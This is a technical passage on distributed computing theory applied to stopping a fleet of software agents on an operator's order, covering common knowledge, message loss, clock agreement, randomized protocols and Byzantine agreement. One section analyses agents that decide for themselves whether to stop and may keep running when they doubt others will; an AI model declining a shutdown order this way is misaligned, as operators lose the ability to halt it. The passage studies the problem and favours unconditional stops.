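All these methods need a network that delivers every message. If the network may lose any message, and agents keep running when they hear nothing, even an eventual joint stop is impossible. The proof uses Theorem 9, which again compares each run with its matching silent run. If a group never has eventual common knowledge of f in the silent run, it never has that knowledge in the other run either. The same holds for epsilon-common knowledge.

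The proof removes messages one at a time, as for Theorem 5. Here members may learn at different times that the group has eventual common knowledge of f, so the proof counts all messages that arrive before the last member learns it. If the network drops the last of these messages, some member other than its receiver has the same history and still knows that the group has eventual common knowledge of f, so the group does have it. Repeating this step until no messages are left shows that the group would also have it in the silent run, which contradicts the assumption.

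Proposition 10 applies this to the generals. Under a protocol that guarantees an eventual joint stop, as soon as one agent stops, the agents have eventual common knowledge that somebody has stopped. In the silent run nobody stops, so they cannot have this knowledge there. By Theorem 9 they cannot have it in any other run either, so no agent ever stops.

The theorem also shows why Halpern and Moses define these states by equations rather than by infinite lists of levels of knowledge. Suppose two agents acknowledge each other's messages forever over the lossy network, and by luck every message arrives. Each finite level of knowledge then holds at some time, but by Theorem 9 the agents never have eventual common knowledge, and they still cannot guarantee that both will stop. If the states were defined by lists of levels, the agents would wrongly count as knowing enough to guarantee it.

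Theorem 9 shows that successful messages over such a network cannot create eventual or epsilon-common knowledge that silence would not, but lost messages still can. In Halpern and Moses's example, the processors R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" at every tick, say once a second. Each sends the next "OK" only if every earlier one from the other has arrived. If the network loses one, its intended receiver stops sending, and the other processor notices a second later. The failure is then epsilon-common knowledge, with epsilon equal to one second.

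If two agents use this scheme and each stops when it falls silent, they stop within a second of each other, even though the network may lose any message. The operator can trigger the stop by telling either agent to fall silent at the next tick, since losing messages cannot turn silence into an "OK". Proposition 10 doesn't apply, because these agents stop in the silent run. Reversing the default this way makes it possible to stop both agents within a second of each other, but does not help them stop simultaneously. However, ordinary message losses also stop the agents. If the network loses 1% of messages, the pair runs for a minute, or 120 messages, without stopping only about 30% of the time.

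Networks that deliver every message, but with no limit on the delay, fall between these cases. They allow an eventual joint stop, but Theorem 11 rules out epsilon-common knowledge for any fixed epsilon, unless the group would also have it if no messages arrived until the epsilon window had passed. If agents keep running until they hear something, an operator therefore cannot guarantee that they will all stop within any fixed time of one another, whether a second or a day.

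The table shows the strongest guarantee on each kind of network for idle agents that keep running when they hear nothing.

| Network | Clocks | Strongest guarantee for a stop on an order |
|---|---|---|
| May lose any message | Any | No joint stop of any kind |
| Delivers every message, with no limit on the delay | Any | Eventual joint stop |
| Delivers every message in 10 to 50 milliseconds | None, or agree to within 50 milliseconds | Joint stop within 40 milliseconds |
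| Delivers every message in 10 to 50 milliseconds | Agree to within 1 millisecond | Joint stop within 1 millisecond |
| Delivers every message in 10 to 50 milliseconds | Perfect and shared | Simultaneous stop |

Even with perfect clocks, agents have to wait until the longest possible message delay has passed before they have common knowledge. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, gives the example of two newspapers that receive a secret. After 3 units of time both editors know the secret, and after 7 each knows that the other knows it. But they have common knowledge of it only after 10, the latest time a message could have arrived.

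### How closely clocks can agree

A stop at a set time is only as tight as the clocks. If machines can set their clocks only by exchanging messages, uncertainty about the delays limits how closely the clocks can agree. Jennifer Lundelius and Nancy Lynch proved in 1984 that n machines cannot guarantee agreement closer than

u(1 − 1/n),

where u is the difference between the longest and the shortest possible delay. They also gave a method that achieves this. In the fleet, u is 40 milliseconds, so the limit is 20 milliseconds for two machines and 39.996 for 10,000. The theorem assumes that every clock runs at exactly the right speed, and clocks that drift can do no better.

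With two machines, A and B, the limit follows from shifting one machine's history, as in the proof of Theorem 8. Suppose every message from A to B takes 10 milliseconds and every message from B to A takes 50. If everything at B had happened 40 milliseconds later, messages from A to B would have taken 50 milliseconds and those from B to A would have taken 10. The network also allows these delays, and each machine would have recorded the same events at the same readings on its own clock. But B's clock would be 40 milliseconds further behind A's. If the clocks are never more than g milliseconds apart, the difference between them can change by at most 2g, so g must be at least 20.

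For more machines, suppose n of them are in a line, and messages take 10 milliseconds up the line and 50 down it. If everything at the upper of two neighbours and beyond had happened 40 milliseconds later, again no machine could detect the difference. This shift puts the upper neighbour's clock back by 40 milliseconds relative to the lower one's, and the two must still agree to within g, so before the shift the upper clock was ahead by at least 40 − g. This holds for all n − 1 pairs of neighbours, so the last clock in the line was ahead of the first by at least (n − 1)(40 − g). These two must also agree to within g, which gives g ≥ 40(1 − 1/n).

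The same limit applies to the stops. If agents could guarantee that they would all stop within a shorter window, each could start a stopwatch when it stopped, and the stopwatches would agree more closely than the theorem allows. The fleet's existing clocks don't help, because clocks that may be 50 milliseconds apart allow the same shifts. So when the 10,000 agents stop on receipt, their window of 40 milliseconds is within 4 microseconds of the shortest possible.

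Outside time sources remove this limit because the machines no longer have to learn the time from one another's messages. If each machine has a satellite receiver, its clock error depends on the receiver and on how fast the machine reads it. If the clocks agree to within 1 millisecond, the controller can send the order 51 milliseconds before the stop time, and the agents stop within 1 millisecond of one another. A gap of that size splits a transfer in about one stop out of 40.

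Better clocks do not help an agent that never receives the order. Satellite receivers can also fail. If a machine loses the satellite signal and its clock drifts by 20 parts per million, the clock gains or loses a millisecond every 50 seconds.

### Different limits for different pairs

A joint stop within epsilon sets the same limit for every pair of agents, which doesn't suit the payment example because the order of the stops matters there. If the debiting agent stops first, the bank loses money. If the crediting agent stops first, some customers' money is held up until somebody completes their transfers. An operator would prefer the crediting agent to stop first and the debiting agent soon afterwards.

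In *Timely Common Knowledge*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2013) work out what agents must know to meet such requirements. For each ordered pair of agents (i, j), δ(i, j) is the longest time that may pass from i's action to j's. If δ(i, j) is negative, j must act at least |δ(i, j)| before i.

Their example is a car wash with three robots. One washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, another washes the right side in 6, and a third dries the car. Drying must start after both sides are clean, but no more than 5 minutes after the first washing robot finishes, or the water leaves stains. Suppose each robot notices a car within 2 minutes of its arrival, without learning when the others notice it. After noticing the car, the right-side robot can start at once, the left-side robot can wait 1 minute, and the drying robot can wait 8 minutes. The first side is then finished no earlier than 5 minutes after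 the car arrives, and both sides are finished by 8 minutes. Drying starts between 8 and 10 minutes after arrival, so the robots always meet the requirements, even though the car's arrival may never become common knowledge among them.

Timely common knowledge gives each agent its own fact xᵢ, which tells when agent i may act. There is one equation for each agent:

xᵢ = Kᵢ(f and, for every other agent j, xⱼ holds at some time no later than δ(i, j) from now)

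Timely common knowledge of f is the greatest solution of these equations taken together. The agents have to act simultaneously if every limit is zero, and only eventually if every limit is infinite.

Suppose the debiting payment agent must stop after the crediting agent, but within 200 milliseconds. The operator can enter the order at the crediting agent, which stops at once and sends a message to the debiting agent. The debiting agent stops when the message arrives. When the crediting agent stops, it knows that the debiting agent will stop within 50 milliseconds, and the debiting agent knows when it stops that the crediting agent already has. If both agents had reached the same point in the list when the crediting agent stopped, at most two debits lack a credit, and no credit lacks a debit.

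Gonczarowski and Moses prove that in tasks like these, where agents respond to an event such as an order, an agent can act only when its own fact xᵢ holds. If any protocol solves the task, the agents can also solve it by each acting as soon as its xᵢ holds. They cannot act sooner with the same messages.

Uneven limits can also make a system faster. Gonczarowski (2012), in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*, describes a storage company with one server in the United States and one in Israel. At first, neither server may update more than 100 milliseconds after the other. An engineer then suggests letting the American server update up to 300 milliseconds after the Israeli one, so that the Israeli server can respond sooner to local customers. If a message to America can take 250 milliseconds, the Israeli server has to wait 150 milliseconds after sending a change before applying it under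 the original limit, but can apply it immediately under the new one.

Gonczarowski also shows that agents cannot meet mutual limits of this kind without a bound on delivery times. A one-way rule, such as "the debiting agent stops only after the crediting agent", works with any delay.

### Redefining common knowledge

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) proposes changing the definition of common knowledge. The usual definition requires everyone to gain the knowledge at the same instant. Participants in an online meeting therefore never gain common knowledge of anything new that someone says, because the sound reaches them after slightly different and uncertain delays. Yet it is hard to see why they should not behave as if they had it.

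Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event at that agent. In their example, a carrier pigeon always arrives with its note 7 to 8 hours after release. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the receiver will know what the note says once the pigeon arrives. The receiver will then know that the sender knew this at the release, and so on without end. Under the new definition, the note is common knowledge between the sender at the release and the receiver at the arrival, even though these events are hours apart.

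The definition replaces "agent i knows f" with the condition that a chosen event happens at agent i at some time in the run and that i knows f whenever it happens. By Theorem 3 of the paper, if an event at one agent guarantees f, then co-occurrence of the chosen events is necessary and sufficient for f to be common knowledge in this sense whenever any of them happens. Events co-occur if, in every possible run, either all of them happen or none do. If the chosen events are the agents' stops, co-occurrence is the same requirement as an eventual joint stop. This form of common knowledge is therefore possible on a network with unlimited delays, but not on one that may lose the order to stop while agents keep running by default. The authors accept this restriction because the useful consequences of common knowledge also fail when messages may be lost.

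They argue that the weaker notion still deserves to be called common knowledge because it has similar consequences. For example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who always arrives within two hours. If the first general starts preparing when the messenger leaves and the second when the messenger arrives, both are ready in time. The generals don't have accurate clocks, so common knowledge in the usual sense does not arise before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. In a family of games like this one, where a failed attack has a payoff of negative infinity, the authors prove that the best equilibrium is for each general to attack as soon as the weaker kind of common knowledge holds.

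The new definition changes what a statement about common knowledge implies, but it does not change what a fleet can do, so a simultaneous stop remains just as hard. An operator using the new definition could truthfully say that the fleet has common knowledge of a stop order even if one agent receives the order an hour after the rest.

### Acting as if common knowledge held

The second answer to the paradox keeps the usual definition but lets agents hold beliefs that are briefly false. Halpern and Moses describe an "eager" rule under which R2 and D2 each treat a message as common knowledge as soon as they send or receive it. R2, the sender, is wrong until the message arrives, but may never find out.

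Halpern and Moses call such beliefs internally knowledge consistent if they are all true in some smaller set of runs, and every history that an agent can have in any run of the system also occurs in that set. Then nothing an agent observes can contradict its beliefs. For R2 and D2, the smaller set contains the runs in which the message arrives instantly. With no other messages and no timestamps, neither processor can tell that the actual run is not one of these. If R2 put the sending time in the message and D2 had a synchronised clock, D2 would notice the delay, and the beliefs would no longer be internally knowledge consistent.

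Halpern and Moses say that processors can safely use the eager rule under reasonable conditions. But internal consistency doesn't guarantee safety, because it covers only what the agents can observe. Suppose the debiting agent sends the crediting agent a stop order over the lossy network, expects no reply, and after 50 milliseconds believes that the order has arrived. The smaller set here is the runs in which the network loses no messages. The debiting agent has the same history whether or not the order arrives, and a crediting agent that never receives the order has the same history as if nobody had sent one. The belief is therefore internally consistent, but if the network loses the order, the bank loses money on 25 transfers a second. If the protocol required an acknowledgement, the debiting agent could at least tell that something had gone wrong when none arrived.

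Fagin and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, based on a specification of what the system must achieve. A simple model, in which everyone acts at once, is adequate if a detailed model with realistic delays meets the same specification. They apply this test to the muddy children puzzle, supposing that each child takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to hear the father or another child. The children still answer correctly, so the simple model is adequate unless the specification also requires them to answer at the same instant.

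For the payment agents on the lossless network, the result of the test depends on the specification. In a simple model with one-second steps, agents that stop on receipt can count as stopping together. If the bank only needs both agents to have stopped before a midnight audit, the detailed model also meets the specification, provided the controller sends the order a few seconds before. If the bank requires a debit for every credit, the detailed model does not meet it, because a 40-millisecond gap can leave one credit unmatched. The bank would then need to use an order that names the last transfer.

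## Stopping with high probability

If a network may lose a stop order, the controller can send it again. No number of copies makes delivery certain, but a few copies can make failure rare. Suppose the controller sends the order k times to each of n agents, and the network loses each copy independently with probability p. An agent misses all its copies with probability pᵏ, so the chance that every agent receives the order is

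(1 − pᵏ)ⁿ.

For the example fleet, p is 1% and n is 10,000.

| Copies per agent | Average number of agents missed | Chance that every agent receives the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

From the third copy on, the chance of failure is close to npᵏ, so each further copy divides it by about 100. A fleet of a million agents needs only one more copy than a fleet of 10,000 to reach the same 99.99% chance of success.

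If the controller sends a copy every 100 milliseconds, the fourth arrives within 350 milliseconds after the first is sent. The operator can then promise that all agents, if they obey, will stop within 5.35 seconds with 99.99% probability. On the lossless network, the figure was 5.05 seconds, with certainty.

If the controller resends the order only to agents that have not acknowledged it, four rounds take about 10,200 orders instead of 40,000. The chance of delivery stays the same, because an agent without the order never acknowledges it. After the four rounds, there is also a 99.8% chance that the controller has all 10,000 acknowledgements and so knows that every agent has the order.

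### When losses come together

The formula assumes the losses are independent, which is not realistic for a severed cable. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) cites arguments that the assumption is realistic for brief, uncorrelated failures of links or network interfaces, for example in wireless networks.

Suppose 1,000 of the agents run in one data centre, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its connection is down when the operator orders a stop. With four copies of the order, the chance of reaching every agent falls from 99.99% to 99.89%. Ten copies raise it to 99.90%, but sending more during the outage cannot raise it further. An outage also leaves all 1,000 agents running, whereas independent losses would usually leave one.

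An average loss rate doesn't reveal this problem. Two networks can each lose 1% of messages, one by dropping them independently and the other by losing everything during outages that last several minutes and working perfectly the rest of the time. A single round of orders misses 100 agents on average in both. But four copies sent in quick succession reach the whole fleet 99.99% of the time on the first network and 99% of the time on the second. The second network's outages affect all agents alike, so none of them stops without the others, but a severed data centre splits the fleet, which violates both the deadline stop and the joint stop.

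Operators usually measure loss rates on ordinary days, but a stop order may come when the agents are flooding the network or when the attack that prompted the order has cut the connection. A second route helps if it fails independently of the first. If two independent routes are each down one time in 1,000, both are down at once one time in a million. Two cables in the same trench are not independent, because one digger can cut both.

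### The best two agents can do against random loss

Fraigniaud and colleagues show that, if message losses are independent, an elaborate exchange of acknowledgements is no safer than plain repetition when the debiting agent has to pass the stop order on to the crediting agent. In their model, two agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds r and then decide. Each starts with a value, which here is 1 if it has the stop order and 0 if it does not. If both start with the same value, they must both decide on it.

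When at least half of all messages arrive, no protocol of this kind can bring the worst-case chance of disagreement below qʳ, where q is the chance of losing a message and r is the number of rounds. The agents reach this limit if the one with the order sends it in every round and the other stops if any copy arrives. With 1% loss and three rounds, the payment agents disagree one time in a million.

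If the network loses more than half of all messages, the agents disagree less often under a different rule, in which each adopts whatever value it receives from the other. At 90% loss, one round of this rule leaves them disagreeing 82% of the time instead of 90%. But an agent that has the order drops it when it learns that the other has none, so the pair may agree to keep running, which makes the rule a poor choice for an operator who wants them to stop.

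*Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, a 2026 sequel by the same three researchers, deals with larger groups whose broadcasts reach either everyone else or no one. If each agent stops when it knows of any order, the worst-case chance of disagreement after one round is q, however many agents there are. The worst case is when only one agent has the order, because it stops alone if its broadcast fails. If a controller outside the group makes the broadcast instead, the agents can't disagree, because the controller doesn't have to stop and the agents either all receive the order in the same round or all miss it. Halpern and Moses's theorem about lost messages doesn't apply to such a network, because an agent that receives the broadcast knows that the others have it too. An agent that receives one of the controller's 10,000 separate messages doesn't know whether the others arrived.

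### When an adversary chooses the losses

An operator who cannot estimate how losses cluster may want a guarantee that holds for every pattern of loss. Computer scientists model this with an adversary who picks the most harmful pattern. Repeating the order does not help, since the adversary can let it through to one agent and drop every copy meant for another. For any deterministic protocol that can stop the agents, some pattern of loss stops some of them and leaves others running. *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols* (Varghese and Lynch, 1992) therefore studies how unlikely disagreement can become when the agents use random numbers.

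The agents exchange messages for r rounds, and each then either stops or keeps running. Each starts out ready to stop or not ready, for instance because it has not received the operator's order. The protocol must meet three conditions:

- If any agent is not ready, all keep running.
- If all are ready and every message arrives, all stop.
- Whatever the adversary does, the chance that some stop and others keep running is at most ε.

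The adversary chooses who is ready and which messages to drop, but cannot see the random numbers. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, sets out the protocol, which works as follows:

1. Every agent keeps a count called its information level, which starts at 0. In each round it sends everything it knows to all the others.
2. An agent reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through someone else. It reaches level 2 when it has heard that all the others are at level 1 or higher, and so on.
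3. Before the first round, agent 1 draws a whole number between 1 and r at random, called the key, and includes it in its messages.
4. After the last round, an agent stops if it knows the key, its level is at least as high as the key, and all agents were ready.

Suppose two agents are both ready and the protocol runs for ten rounds. If every message arrives, both agents reach level 10, which is at least as high as any key, so both stop. Now suppose the adversary lets the first six rounds through, drops one of the two messages in round 7, and drops every message after that. One agent ends at level 7 and the other at level 6. If the key is 6 or less, both stop, and if it is 8 or more, both keep running. They disagree only if the key is 7, which has a probability of one in ten.

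The adversary cannot do better with any other pattern. An agent reaches a level only after hearing that every other agent has reached the level below, and levels never fall, so any two agents end at most one level apart. They disagree only if the key equals the higher of their two levels. The levels depend on which messages arrive, not on the key, so the adversary has to guess the key, and the chance of disagreement is at most 1/r.

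This requires the key to stay secret, so the agents would have to encrypt their messages. An adversary who could read the key in agent 1's first message could cut the exchange at exactly that level every time, so that some agents stop and others don't.

The guarantee improves slowly with more rounds. The table compares this protocol, run by two agents against an adversary, with two agents repeating the order over a network that loses each message independently with probability 1%.

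| Rounds | Chance of disagreement, independent losses | Worst-case chance of disagreement, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 33% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

In the example fleet, each round lasts 100 milliseconds to allow for message delivery and for clocks that are 50 milliseconds apart. The agents would need 10 seconds to reduce the worst case to 1%, and almost 17 minutes to reduce it to 0.01%. If all 10,000 agents message one another, each round also requires about 100 million messages.

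Agents that are unlikely to disagree may still be unlikely to stop. If the adversary drops every message after the first of ten rounds, both agents are at level 1 and stop only if the key is 1, so they keep running 90% of the time. If it drops every message from the start, they always keep running. This is the trade-off in Varghese and Lynch's title between safety (the agents do not split) and liveness (they act). Aspnes notes that the first condition suits databases, where no site should commit a transaction that another would abort. In a shutdown, it gives every agent that has missed the order a veto. The protocol therefore suits a planned halt of linked agents, where a split is worse than a delay, but not an emergency.

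### The exact bound, and what the levels mean

Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can bring the worst-case chance of disagreement below 1/(r + 1), which is slightly below the 1/r that their protocol achieves. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Knight, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) raised this limit to 1/r, matching what the protocol achieves.

An agent at level 0 has not heard from some other agent, which might not be ready, so it must keep running. An agent at level 1 cannot rule out that another agent is at level 0 and therefore certain to keep running. For any one pattern of lost messages, two agents' chances of stopping can differ by at most ε, because otherwise they would disagree with probability greater than ε. The agent at level 1 therefore stops with probability at most ε. By the same reasoning, an agent at level 2 stops with probability at most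 2ε, and an agent at level r with probability at most rε. But if all agents are ready and every message arrives, they reach level r and must stop with certainty, so ε must be at least 1/r.

The older proof, as Aspnes gives it, let an agent at level 0 stop with probability up to ε, which accounts for the extra 1 in r + 1. The new limit depends on the strict first condition, under which a single unready agent keeps all the others running. The proof by Knight and colleagues supports a chance of disagreement of at least 1/r for the worst pattern of message losses. They word their theorem as if this held for every run, but agents that are all ready and lose no messages never disagree.

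They also prove that information levels measure nested knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows which agents were ready, and each further level adds exactly one "everyone knows." This explains how the protocol works without common knowledge. If agents always stopped at seven levels of knowledge, the adversary could leave one agent at seven and another at six, so that only the first would stop. Any fixed number of levels has the same problem, so the protocol uses a number the adversary doesn't know and therefore can't target.

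Improvement with r is slow because the adversary can block every message. Knight and colleagues also consider a network in which at least one message gets through in every round, and there the lower limit on disagreement shrinks to a constant times 3⁻ʳ. They do not give a protocol that reaches this limit, but the limit would allow a much faster one. An operator who can rule out a complete block, for instance because an attacker can jam only one direction at a time, may therefore need far fewer rounds.

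### Agents that weigh whether to stop

So far the agents have followed a rule that the operator chose. An agent that decides for itself may refuse to stop because it doubts that the others will. The economist Ariel Rubinstein described an extreme case in 1989, the electronic mail game, which can be applied to the payment agents.

The probability that a stop is necessary is less than one half, and the debiting agent learns whether it is. If a stop is necessary, the debiting agent's machine automatically sends a message to the crediting agent's machine. Each machine automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until the network loses one. Each agent sees how many messages its own machine has sent, then chooses whether to stop.

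If a stop is necessary, both agents gain M by stopping together, and an agent that carries on gains nothing. If no stop is necessary, they gain M by carrying on together. In either case, an agent that stops alone loses L, which is larger than M.

Suppose the debiting agent carries on when no stop is necessary. With 1% loss, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If the crediting agent has received nothing, then most probably no stop is necessary, so it carries on.
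2. Suppose a stop is necessary, but the debiting agent has received no confirmation. Either the network lost its message, with a probability of 1%, or it lost the confirmation, with a probability of 0.99 × 1%. So the chance that the message never arrived is 1/1.99, or 50.25%. In that case the crediting agent carries on, by step 1. Stopping would bring the debiting agent at most 0.4975M − 0.5025L, which is negative, so it carries on.
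3. Suppose the crediting agent has received one message, but no answer to its confirmation. There is again a 50.25% chance that the confirmation never arrived. The debiting agent is then in the position of step 2 and carries on, so the crediting agent does too.

The same step applies to any number of messages. The machines send 100 messages on average before the network loses one, and when a stop is necessary, both agents know it 99% of the time. Yet they never stop in the only equilibrium of this kind (a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own). Rubinstein doubted that real players would behave this way, for example that someone who saw the number 17 on the screen would hold back.

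Both agents would do better under a fixed rule that each stops as soon as it knows a stop is necessary. They would then stop together 99% of the time, and with L equal to 2M, the debiting agent would gain 0.97M on average. But when no confirmation came, the debiting agent would do better to break the rule, and the crediting agent, anticipating this, would break it too.

Gonczarowski and Moses contrast the electronic mail game with their online meeting, whose participants can safely act as if they had common knowledge. The game's players have many levels of knowledge but none of the benefits of common knowledge, so a better definition of it would not help them.

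### Common p-belief

Also in 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found an approximation to common knowledge that does preserve its benefits. An agent p-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. Common p-belief tolerates a small doubt at every level, whereas many levels of certainty followed by a doubt, as in the electronic mail game, can prevent a group from coordinating. Monderer and Samet proved that if players are very likely to have common p-belief of the payoffs, with p close to 1, they can do nearly as well as with common knowledge. More precisely, each equilibrium under common knowledge has a close counterpart from which no player can gain much by deviating.

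The payment agents can reach this state if their machines stop sending confirmations. Suppose the debiting agent sends the order once and gets no reply, whether or not the order arrives. It believes with 99% probability that the order arrived, and if the crediting agent has the order, it knows that the debiting agent sent it. So whenever the order arrives, the agents have common 0.99-belief that a stop is necessary. With confirmations, they never have common p-belief of this for any p above one half, because the agent still waiting for an answer always thinks it more likely than not that its last message didn't arrive.

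An agent does better by stopping if it believes the other will stop with probability above L/(L + M), which is two thirds if L is 2M. Both agents can therefore plan to stop on a single unconfirmed order, and neither has a reason to depart from that plan if L is less than 99M. Gonczarowski and Moses likewise replace common knowledge with a version of common p-belief in coordinated-attack games where the penalty for a failed attack is finite.

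The same test applies to all 10,000 agents if stopping is worthwhile only when everyone else stops. After two copies of the order, an agent that has received it assigns a 37% probability that all the others have it too, so with L equal to 2M it does not stop. After three copies the probability is 99%, and stopping becomes worthwhile if the agent expects the others to stop on the order. The controller can collect acknowledgements for its own records without confirming them to the agents.

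Common p-belief makes a joint stop possible but does not guarantee it. If every agent expects the others to ignore the order, ignoring it is also an equilibrium, however many copies of the order arrive. The operator must therefore also give each agent a reason to expect the others to stop.

The electronic mail game does not apply to a fleet that follows a fixed protocol, because its agents do not weigh whether to stop. The operator needs to know only the probability of delivery, or the 1/r bound if an adversary may choose which messages are lost. Common p-belief can still describe what such a fleet has achieved, since it depends on the probabilities and not on anyone's choices. The game matters when agents decide for themselves, for example because different companies run them or because they are instructed to weigh the disadvantages of stopping. Making the stop unconditional is then safer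 than adding confirmations to reassure the agents.

The operator can also change the payoffs. In the electronic mail game with 1% message loss, if the penalty for stopping alone is less than 0.99M, both agents can stop as soon as they know that a stop is necessary, and neither gains by holding back. A script that reverses unmatched transfers could lower the penalty that far. Where each agent does harm by itself, an agent that shares the operator's aims has no reason to wait for the others.

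## Joint stopping when some agents crash or lie

A joint stop can fail because of the agents as well as the network. An agent's machine may crash, its connection may drop some messages, or the agent may send false ones. To isolate these problems, suppose the network itself delivers every message within 50 milliseconds and at most t agents are faulty.

If the controller crashes halfway through sending the stop order, only half the fleet may receive it. To fix this, each agent can forward the order to all the others before it stops. Once any agent that does not crash has the order, the others receive it within 50 milliseconds, so idle agents that do not crash stop within 50 milliseconds of one another.

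Having every agent forward the order to everyone takes about 100 million messages. If at most ten agents can crash, the fleet can instead use 11 agents as relays. Each agent forwards the order to the relays, and each relay forwards it to the whole fleet, which takes about 220,000 messages. At least one relay keeps running, so the window grows only to 100 milliseconds.

A simultaneous stop takes longer to arrange, because each agent must also know that the others are stopping at the same moment.

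### Simultaneous Byzantine agreement

Computer scientists usually model this problem as a series of rounds. In each round, every agent sends messages to the others and receives the messages they sent in that round. As before, a round takes 100 milliseconds in the example fleet. "Simultaneous" here means in the same round, so if the agents' clocks are up to 50 milliseconds apart, the agents can stop up to 50 milliseconds apart.

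Each agent starts with a preference. Here, it prefers to stop if it has received the operator's order and to continue if it has not. In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, as van der Meyden (2025) defines it in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, the agents must meet three conditions:

- Each agent decides at most once.
- If a non-faulty agent decides on a value, all non-faulty agents decide on that value in the same round.
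- At least one agent preferred that value at the start.

Most versions also require every non-faulty agent to decide eventually. The name comes from a 1982 paper about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors, but researchers also use it for agents that only crash.

If only some agents have the stop order, these conditions allow the fleet to continue. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) discusses the distributed firing squad problem, which matches a shutdown more closely. An outside source may send a signal to some of the agents at unpredictable times. If a non-faulty agent receives it, all non-faulty agents must later fire in the same round, and if nobody receives it, none of them may fire. Replacing "fire" with "halt" gives a simultaneous stop on an operator's order.

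### Why common knowledge is the exact condition

Whenever the non-faulty agents stop under such a protocol, they have common knowledge of the stop, as in a fleet without faults. The earlier proof needs one adjustment because an agent may not know whether it is faulty. It only needs to know that if it is non-faulty, all non-faulty agents are stopping. Van der Meyden calls this weaker state "belief" and the corresponding state of the group "common belief".

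Moses and Tuttle prove that common knowledge in this adjusted sense is also sufficient. In their protocol, every agent sends its complete history to all the others in every round. The agents stop as soon as they have common knowledge that some agent received the order. All members of a group gain common knowledge at the same time, so the agents stop in the same round. No other protocol gives the agents more information, so none can stop them earlier, whatever the pattern of failures.

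Messages can create common knowledge here, although they cannot do so on a network that may lose any message. The agents share the round number, and they know that at most t of them are faulty.

"Non-faulty" could mean that an agent never fails, or that it hasn't failed yet. Van der Meyden shows that for crashes and dropped messages, the two meanings lead to the same requirement. Suppose two agents have worked correctly so far, but one will crash tomorrow. In another possible run, neither ever crashes, and each agent's history up to now is the same as in the first run. The agents must stop together in the run without crashes, and since their histories match, they also stop together in the first run.

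### Crashes that might happen

An agent that crashes sends nothing afterwards, and its last messages may reach only some of the others. A simple protocol called FloodSet, which Nancy Lynch described in 1996, tolerates up to t crashes and takes t + 1 rounds. In each round, every agent sends all the preferences it has heard of. After round t + 1, the agents apply the same rule to the preferences they have collected, such as stopping if anyone preferred to stop.

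At most t rounds can reveal a new crash, so at least one of the t + 1 rounds reveals none. In that round, all surviving agents hear from the same senders, so their lists are identical from then on.

Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses proved that simultaneous agreement can take t + 1 rounds even when no agent crashes. The case of three agents A, B and C, of which at most one may crash, shows why. Suppose they could decide after a single round when nothing fails, and compare four runs:

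1. All messages arrive, and the agents decide on some value.
2. C crashes after its message has reached A but not B. A has the same history as in run 1 and decides on the same value, so B must do so too.
3. C crashes before sending anything. B has the same history as in run 2, so A and B again decide on that value.
4. C starts with the opposite preference and crashes before sending anything. A and B have the same histories as in run 3 and make the same decision.

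We can go back through the runs, restoring C's messages with the opposite preference, and the decision stays the same. So C's preference doesn't affect the decision, and by the same argument neither does A's or B's. The agents would then make the same decision whether they all preferred to stop or all preferred to continue, which the third condition forbids.

Each additional possible crash can prolong this uncertainty by one round. If t is 10, the example fleet therefore needs 11 rounds, or 1.1 seconds, even when every machine works. Allowing for 100 crashes would take 10.1 seconds.

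### How early crashes shorten the wait

Agents can sometimes decide sooner when more of them crash. Suppose at most t = 10 agents can crash, and ten crash before sending anything. The survivors notice this in round 1 and know that no other agent can crash. They exchange what they know in round 2 and can then decide.

Moses and Raynal (2008), in *Revisiting Simultaneous Consensus with Crash Failures*, set out Dwork and Moses's general rule. For each round r, take the number of crashed agents that at least one survivor has noticed by the end of that round, and subtract r. The largest result, or zero if none is positive, is the waste D. The earliest round in which the agents can decide together is

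t + 1 − D,

provided at least two agents are sure to survive. The name "waste" reflects the viewpoint of an adversary who wants to delay the decision. Such an adversary does best to reveal no more than one crash per round, and wastes rounds by revealing several early on.

Moses and Raynal also give a simple algorithm that always achieves this bound. In each round, agents send their current value and a list of the agents that were silent in the previous round. From these lists, each agent calculates a horizon:

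(r − 1) + (t + 1) − (crashes noticed by the end of round r − 1).

Each agent stores the smallest horizon so far and decides when the round number reaches it. Suppose t is 10 and four agents crash before sending anything. The horizon is 11 in round 1 and 1 + 11 − 4 = 8 in round 2. If no more agents crash, the horizon rises to 9 in round 3, but the remaining agents keep the smaller value and decide in round 8.

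If the agents need to agree but not to decide in the same round, they can finish sooner when few of them crash. With f actual crashes, they need at most min(f + 2, t + 1) rounds. The table compares the two requirements for t = 10.

| Crashes | Waste D | Simultaneous decision | Latest decision without simultaneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Round 11 | Round 2 |
| One, noticed in round 1 | 0 | Round 11 | Round 3 |
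| Four, noticed in round 1 | 3 | Round 8 | Round 6 |
| Ten, one noticed in each of rounds 1 to 10 | 0 | Round 11 | Round 11 |
| Ten, noticed in round 1 | 9 | Round 2 | Round 11 |

The last column gives the worst case for each number of crashes. If all ten crashes happen in round 1, agents that don't have to decide at the same time can still use the simultaneous protocol and finish in round 2.

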